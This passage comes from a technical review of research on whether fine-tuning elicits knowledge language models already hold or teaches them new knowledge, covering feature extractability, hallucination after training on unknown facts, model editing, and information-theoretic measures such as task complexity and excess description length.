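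These results complicate the idea of elicitation, because a fact that fine-tuning fails to bring out may still be in the weights in a form that fine-tuning cannot reach. Adding the questions about half of the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The model could learn the facts from the text, but it had to store them differently from the start.

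### When two features fit the training data

Readability may also determine which of two rules a model learns when the training data support both. On MNLI, for example, a model can learn to judge from meaning whether one sentence follows from another, or it can learn the shortcut that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. The shortcut fails on "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer", but it was right for 90% of the training examples to which it applied. BERT learned the shortcut, even though probes can recover who did what from its hidden states with more than 90% accuracy.

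Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the choice depends on two quantities. One is the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The other is how easy the true feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, which they measured with Voita and Titov's code length:

$$\text{relative extractability}=\frac{\text{code length of the shortcut}}{\text{code length of the true feature}}$$

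They first tested the idea with a small recurrent network and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the true feature was whether it contained a 1, the two code lengths were similar (0.36 and 0.29 kilobits), and the network learned the right rule from 200 counterexamples among 200,000 training sequences. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, its code length was 398 kilobits, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large share of the training data.

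Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets with different pairs of features. Relative extractability again correlated significantly with how well the models learned the true feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also favors more extractable features.

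However, Lovering and colleagues did not freeze any weights when they measured code length. Their classifiers could change the whole network, so a short code means that a feature is easy to learn from the pretrained weights, though it may not be linearly readable beforehand. This makes it less surprising that code length predicts fine-tuning, and brings the measure closer to the transferability of parameters. They also note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal, and suggest changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning by training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing.

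### Facts that a model half knows

Mehri and Schütze found recall a weaker predictor than readability, but they measured recall over whole relations. For an individual fact, even occasional recall can predict how fast a model learns it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the identifier.

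The model's most probable answer was right for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% after 20 passes through the data. The model learned an identifier in an average of 2.9 passes if it had latent knowledge of it and 11.4 if it had none. It was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a fact in any given pass if it had latent knowledge of that fact, after adjustment for how often the terms and identifiers appear in medical publications and databases. This ratio is an average, because the effect of latent knowledge changed during training.

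In a second experiment, training on 400 gene-related terms also corrected the answers for 22 of 379 terms that were not in the training data. These gains were heavily concentrated among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge. Identifiers are nearly arbitrary numbers, so the model could hardly have inferred those of the terms outside the training data from the training examples. Fine-tuning probably just made some correct answers more likely, which is elicitation. Some of the gains may have been temporary, since Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted a term if the model got it right after any pass. The model also got worse on some terms. Of the 43 identifiers in the experiment that it knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training.

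### What happens when the facts are unknown

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had earlier studied such losses in Google's PaLM 2-S. They sorted questions into four groups according to how reliably the pretrained model answered them. The prompts each contained four example questions, and for every question they tried ten different sets of examples. They then fine-tuned the model on facts from one group at a time and tested it on other questions. Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest. The accuracies in percent were:

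| How often the model's most probable answer to the training questions was right | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, early stopping | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Never, but some sampled answers were right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never, and no sampled answer was right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

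The model learned unknown facts slowly. By the time early stopping ended training, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, so the unknown facts had done little harm. Longer training on unknown facts made it wrong about nearly half of the facts it had always answered correctly. In mixed training sets, a linear formula predicted test accuracy well ($R^2=0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

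Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned all of them.

Training on facts that the model sometimes got right helped most, mainly because it improved the model's answers to other questions of the same kind. This supports the view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it has already learned. However, training for 50 passes on facts that the model produced only when sampling also made it worse at recalling facts it knew well, so latent knowledge does not prevent damage.

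In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) later found a related effect in longer answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on human-written replies, edited to vary the share of claims that the base model could consistently recall, then asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 51.8% of the claims in the answers when all the factual claims in training were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. Accuracy therefore did not fall steadily as the share of unknown claims rose, although the 2024 formula might suggest that it would. The model trained only on known claims also declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, so its higher accuracy probably came partly from avoiding people it could recall little about.

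Researchers are still studying what causes the damage. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the damage to forgetting, in which new facts interfere with the representations of old ones, and reduces it by limiting how much training can change stored facts. Becker and colleagues themselves emphasise that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. The fall in accuracy on well-known facts fits the forgetting explanation better, while the change in refusals suggests that training also affects when a model answers.

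### Where a fact seems to be and where to change it

If researchers could find the layer that stores a fact, it would seem the obvious place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which made the right answer much less probable, then copied hidden activations from a clean run into the noisy one at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores:

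$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the run with noise. If copying the activations at some layers raised the second probability to 0.462, the tracing effect at those layers would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7%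 of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME leaves little variation to explain, because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The other editing methods and goals left more variation to explain. They included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and fine-tuning one or five layers under a limit on how far the weights could move. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

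Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same main vector, so a strong edit at one layer can override what others contribute. Researchers can use tracing to find which activations carry a fact during a computation, and editing to find which weights can change the answer. The study covered short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, so results might differ for larger models or other methods.

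Probes of BERT also predicted poorly which layers mattered for fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze's result is compatible with this because they compared relations rather than layers. They let the probe use a suitable layer for each relation and fine-tuned the whole network. How well the probe could read a relation therefore predicted which facts training could build on, but it didn't identify the weights that had to change.

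## Measuring how much information adaptation adds

Two recent proposals measure in bits how much information an adaptation adds to a model. The number of trained parameters or examples doesn't show this directly. A LoRA update with millions of parameters can teach a model almost nothing from a history book, and one sentence in a prompt can change every answer. One of the proposals arose from a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis.

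### A hypothesis with undefined terms

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in their 2023 paper on LIMA, a LLaMA model they fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and replies. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues quote it, the hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". Alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, would only teach it which formats to use with people. According to an expert-written answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on summarising scientific literature, human judges rated LIMA's replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhao, Gong and colleagues cite further evidence that fine-tuning mostly affects stylistic tokens.

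Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged it using tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, which were either LIMA's or examples of the task itself, and asked GPT-4o which of the two resulting models gave the better answers. The results, in percent, were:

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version | GPT-4o preferred the task version |
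|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
| Questions that need several steps | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

On mathematics, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the model that got far fewer problems right, apparently because of its chatty style. Preference ratings can therefore make a model look better at a task than it is.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of task data. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped decreasing after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing until the full training set of 7,500 was used. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is an over-simplification at best.

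Whether these results count against the hypothesis depends on what "capabilities" means. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the extra examples may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had. Another of their results fits this reading. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, then trained the model on multi-step questions that contained nothing about those events. Its accuracy on direct questions about the events rose from 8% to 32%, which must reflect better use of what it already knew, or better guessing.

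Later work has the same ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small amount of supervised training on form alone taught a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the format, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. This result alone does not show whether the better reasoning was new to the model.

### The shortest program that does the task

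Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with a length. They define a task $T$ by its inputs and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches this score:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

They also define a conditional version, $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, in which the program can use a model's weights $\theta$ without paying for their length. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

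$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would have to contain a good deal of English as well as arithmetic. If the shortest such program took a billion bits, and access to a pretrained model cut this to 10,000 bits, the model would supply nearly all the information the task requires.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Because the definition includes the target score, slow improvement with more data no longer refutes the hypothesis. A short program might reach 75%, while 95% takes a much longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff between superficial and deep, so they plot the whole trade-off between program length and score.

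The definition also puts very different methods on one scale, because each can be written as a Python script plus some stored data. For a prompt, the script stores the text in compressed form and places it before every question. The pretrained model compresses the text, so text it predicts well takes few bits.

For fine-tuning on a subset of the data, the script stores the training examples with the online code that Voita and Titov used for probing, extended to encode the questions as well as the answers. The model trains on each batch after decoding it, so running the script also fine-tunes the model.

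For an adapter, the script stores the trained weights at 16 bits each. The rank-8 LoRA described earlier would take about 67 million bits, or 8.4 megabytes, while TinyLoRA's thirteen numbers would take 208 bits.

The measure includes only the information in the finished program, not the data or computation used to find it. A given adapter therefore counts as adding the same amount of information whether it was trained on 100 examples or 395,000.

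### From a few kilobits to several gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pretrained models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program was also a prompt, its text took about 650 bits.

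For comparison, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on measurements of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model could store about 115 billion bits, more than 20 million times the length of the program.

Higher scores required much longer programs. At 1.2 million bits, about the size of one image file, the larger Olmo 3 reached 78.4%, and longer programs did not raise this substantially. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether replies follow checkable rules such as "do not use commas", the models needed just over 10 million bits to reach their best scores. Data subsets generally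 worked best at medium program lengths, and adapters at the longest.

The same methods achieved little on random weights. The best scores found for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in percent, were:

| Weights | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 26.6 |
| Pretrained | 67.6 | 68.5 |

The random model's IFEval score is above zero, presumably because nonsensical text can still follow some instructions, such as avoiding commas. On GSM8K, the comparison is strong evidence that the ability to solve its math problems depends on pretraining, since training on 395,000 examples could not replace pretraining.

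The program that brought the smaller Olmo 3 to its best GSM8K score was about 5 million bits long, while SmolLM3's was about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so SmolLM3's program was presumably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The shortest program is probably far smaller, because a program could produce the same weights by storing the training data and repeating the training exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of the whole training set at about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes.

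They also note that for SmolLM3, even BitDelta, which compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per weight, would leave those changes at a hundred times the size of the training set.

Post-training, the supervised and reinforcement learning that developers do after pretraining, sharply reduced how long the programs needed to be. With the post-trained versions of both models, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect, because post-training had already put the necessary changes into the weights. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

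The short length of these programs does not show that post-training added little information. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes. The post-training data for both models included material based on the GSM8K training set and on IFEval's rules, so part of the drop in program length may come from training aimed directly at these tests. To separate out this effect, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the comparison on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

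### What a program's length can prove

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so these lengths are upper bounds. The length of a program that works limits how much information the adaptation can have added, but a short program may exist even if nobody has found it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried storing a few training batches together with weights for how much each batch should change each layer, but this did not produce shorter programs for the same scores. They could not tell whether their earlier programs were already close to optimal or the new method was poor.

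The adapter lengths are probably too high. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that LoRA adapters memorise a couple of bits per trained parameter, far fewer than the 16 the program uses to store each one. Better compression might therefore make these programs several times shorter.

The measured complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching to another language provably changes it by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of several gigabytes but could be significant for a program of 4,358 bits, most of which may be the script itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count Python or its libraries toward the program's length, including the library that does the compression.

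Nobody has measured $C(T_\delta)$, the program length needed without any model, for these tasks, so the information $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ is also unknown. GSM8K almost certainly needs a long program without a language model, but this is an assumption that the experiments did not test.

### Counting what training absorbs

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a particular training run takes from its data in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They want to distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, which adds a new one. Their reasons include safety, because someone with few resources might elicit a dangerous ability, whereas teaching one would take much more information.

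Their measure also starts from the online code, whose length is the sum of the model's losses, in bits, on the labels it has yet to train on. But some of that information may be unpredictable even after training, for example because human labellers disagree. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

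Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on test data. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose a model trains on four examples with losses of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits. It gave the first correct label a probability of 1/8 and the last about 0.71. If its final test loss is 0.4 bits, then

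$$\mathrm{EDL}=6.5-4\times0.4=4.9\text{ bits}$$

The model has learned 4.9 bits that help it predict new labels, and the other 1.6 bits are still unpredictable. More passes through the data don't increase the first sum, because the labels have already been sent. If those passes lower the test loss, the EDL rises, because the model has extracted more information from the same labels.

### Random labels, decisive examples and formats

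Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases to show how the measure behaves. In one, each label is chosen at random from four equally likely options, so it takes 2 bits to encode, and 100 examples take 200 bits. The final model cannot predict new labels any better, so 100 new examples would also take 200 bits, and the EDL is zero. Memorising the training labels does not raise the EDL, because the model could only guess each label before training on it. If memorising makes the model overconfident and raises its test loss to 2.5 bits per label, the EDL falls to −50 bits.

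A single example can be enough to determine which rule to follow. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which predicts a different label for every question. The first label takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, so later labels take none. The EDL is only 3 bits, but the example shortens the encoding of every later label by 3 bits. This is a clear case of elicitation because the model can already apply all eight rules, and the example only selects one.

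A yes-or-no label can also carry 3 bits. This happens when the answer is "yes" but seven of the eight rules predict "no", so the model gave "yes" a probability of 1/8. Donoway and colleagues state that, in general, one example can carry at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which would be 1 bit here. That limit applies to the average over possible labels, and a single unlikely label can exceed it.

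Teaching looks different when a task has many separate parts. Suppose a task requires 100 concepts, the model learns each from one example, and each learned concept saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. Examples arrive at random. After 20 examples, the model has absorbed about 0.09 bits per example, because what it has learned rarely applies to a test question. The figure peaks at about 0.30 bits after 179 examples, when the model has learned most of the concepts, then falls to 0.10 after 1,000, because most new examples repeat concepts it has already learned. Donoway and colleagues therefore treat an early rise in EDL per example as a sign of teaching, and a steady fall as a sign of elicitation.

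Learning a format can hide the rise. Suppose the required reply is "The answer is 12". The wording takes 10 bits to encode the first time and none afterwards, while the number takes 4 bits every time for as long as the model cannot do the task. After one example, the EDL is $14-4=10$ bits. After ten examples, it is $50-40=10$ bits, or 1 bit per example. This fall in EDL per example looks like elicitation, although the model still cannot do the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand. Such a measurement could separate the two things that Raghavendra and colleagues found improving at different speeds.

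The average can also hide a rare skill. If a new rule saves 2 bits on each question it applies to, but applies to only 1% of test questions, it reduces the average test loss by 0.02 bits. A dangerous ability that matters in few cases could therefore have little effect on the measured total.

### Telling elicitation from teaching in experiments

Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. EDL per token fell steadily in the elicitation tasks but rose at first in the teaching tasks. It dropped to nearly zero when the labels were shuffled.

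In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught the model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the relevant amounts of information fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This supports a causal interpretation because the researchers had supplied the prior skill themselves. *Bits That Count*, which reports these experiments, also covers reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

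In the same experiments, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL exceeded a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. For the rank-8 adapter with 4.2 million parameters, that is 42,000 to 420,000 bits for elicitation and over 4 million for teaching. The teaching threshold is close to the couple of bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured. The elicitation threshold is harder to explain by limited capacity, because the same parameters can evidently store far more when a model learns something new. Donoway and colleagues do not settle what causes the thresholds.

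*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* approaches the same distinction by limiting the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits. As in the experiments on intrinsic dimension, gaining the last few points of performance takes many more parameters than reaching a rough solution.

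Elicitation may need hardly any outside information at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds mutually predictable and that breaks few logical rules, by maximising

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

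The constant $\alpha$ balances the two parts. A typical logical rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right. Without such rules, the algorithm could make labels predictable by giving every example the same label. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and corrects contradictions as they arise.

Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones for judging solutions to mathematics problems and recognising true statements. On both tasks, the model had often done no better than guessing before training. The only outside information about the task was its description and the logical rules, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from what the model had already learned.

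The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems would lead it to that rule. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that no technique they tested worked reliably on three difficulties that are more realistic than this one.

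The poems also show that the boundary between elicitation and teaching depends on the definition. The model cannot guess the rule, so someone has to tell it. But it can recognise the word "sun", and a few labelled pairs would probably be enough for it to identify the rule. That would look like elicitation by Donoway and colleagues' measure.

### Where the two measures disagree

Task complexity and EDL usually lead to the same conclusion, that a model already has an ability if a few kilobits are enough to bring it out. Their results can differ because task complexity describes the best possible program, while EDL describes a particular way of training.

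The training settings alone can change EDL. Suppose the model in the earlier example uses such a low learning rate that each of the four labels takes 3 bits to encode on the first pass, but later passes still reduce its test loss to 0.4. The EDL is now $12-1.6=10.4$ bits instead of 4.9, although the final model is equally good. Task complexity would not change, because it depends only on the starting weights and the task. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL depends on the training method, since some methods extract information more efficiently, but comparisons should therefore use the same method. EDL is also defined only for supervised training so far, whereas a program can store an adapter trained by reinforcement learning as easily as any other.

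The measures differ more on multiplication. A Python program can multiply two long numbers with a single operator, so the task's complexity is tiny even without a language model. Access to the model's weights can shorten that program by hardly any bits, so $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ is close to zero whether or not the model can multiply. But a network that has to learn multiplication within its own layers may need many examples, and its EDL could be large. EDL is therefore more useful here for measuring what the network itself has learned.

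The opposite can happen with facts that a model can recite but not use, such as those Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned from one biography per person. If fine-tuning leaves the test loss high, EDL remains low, as it does with random labels. A short program might still get the answers by having the model recite the biography from the person's name and then copying the employer. Judged by task complexity, the weights would then contain the facts, but EDL would barely differ between this model and one never trained on them. A low EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if training has also raised the test score substantially.
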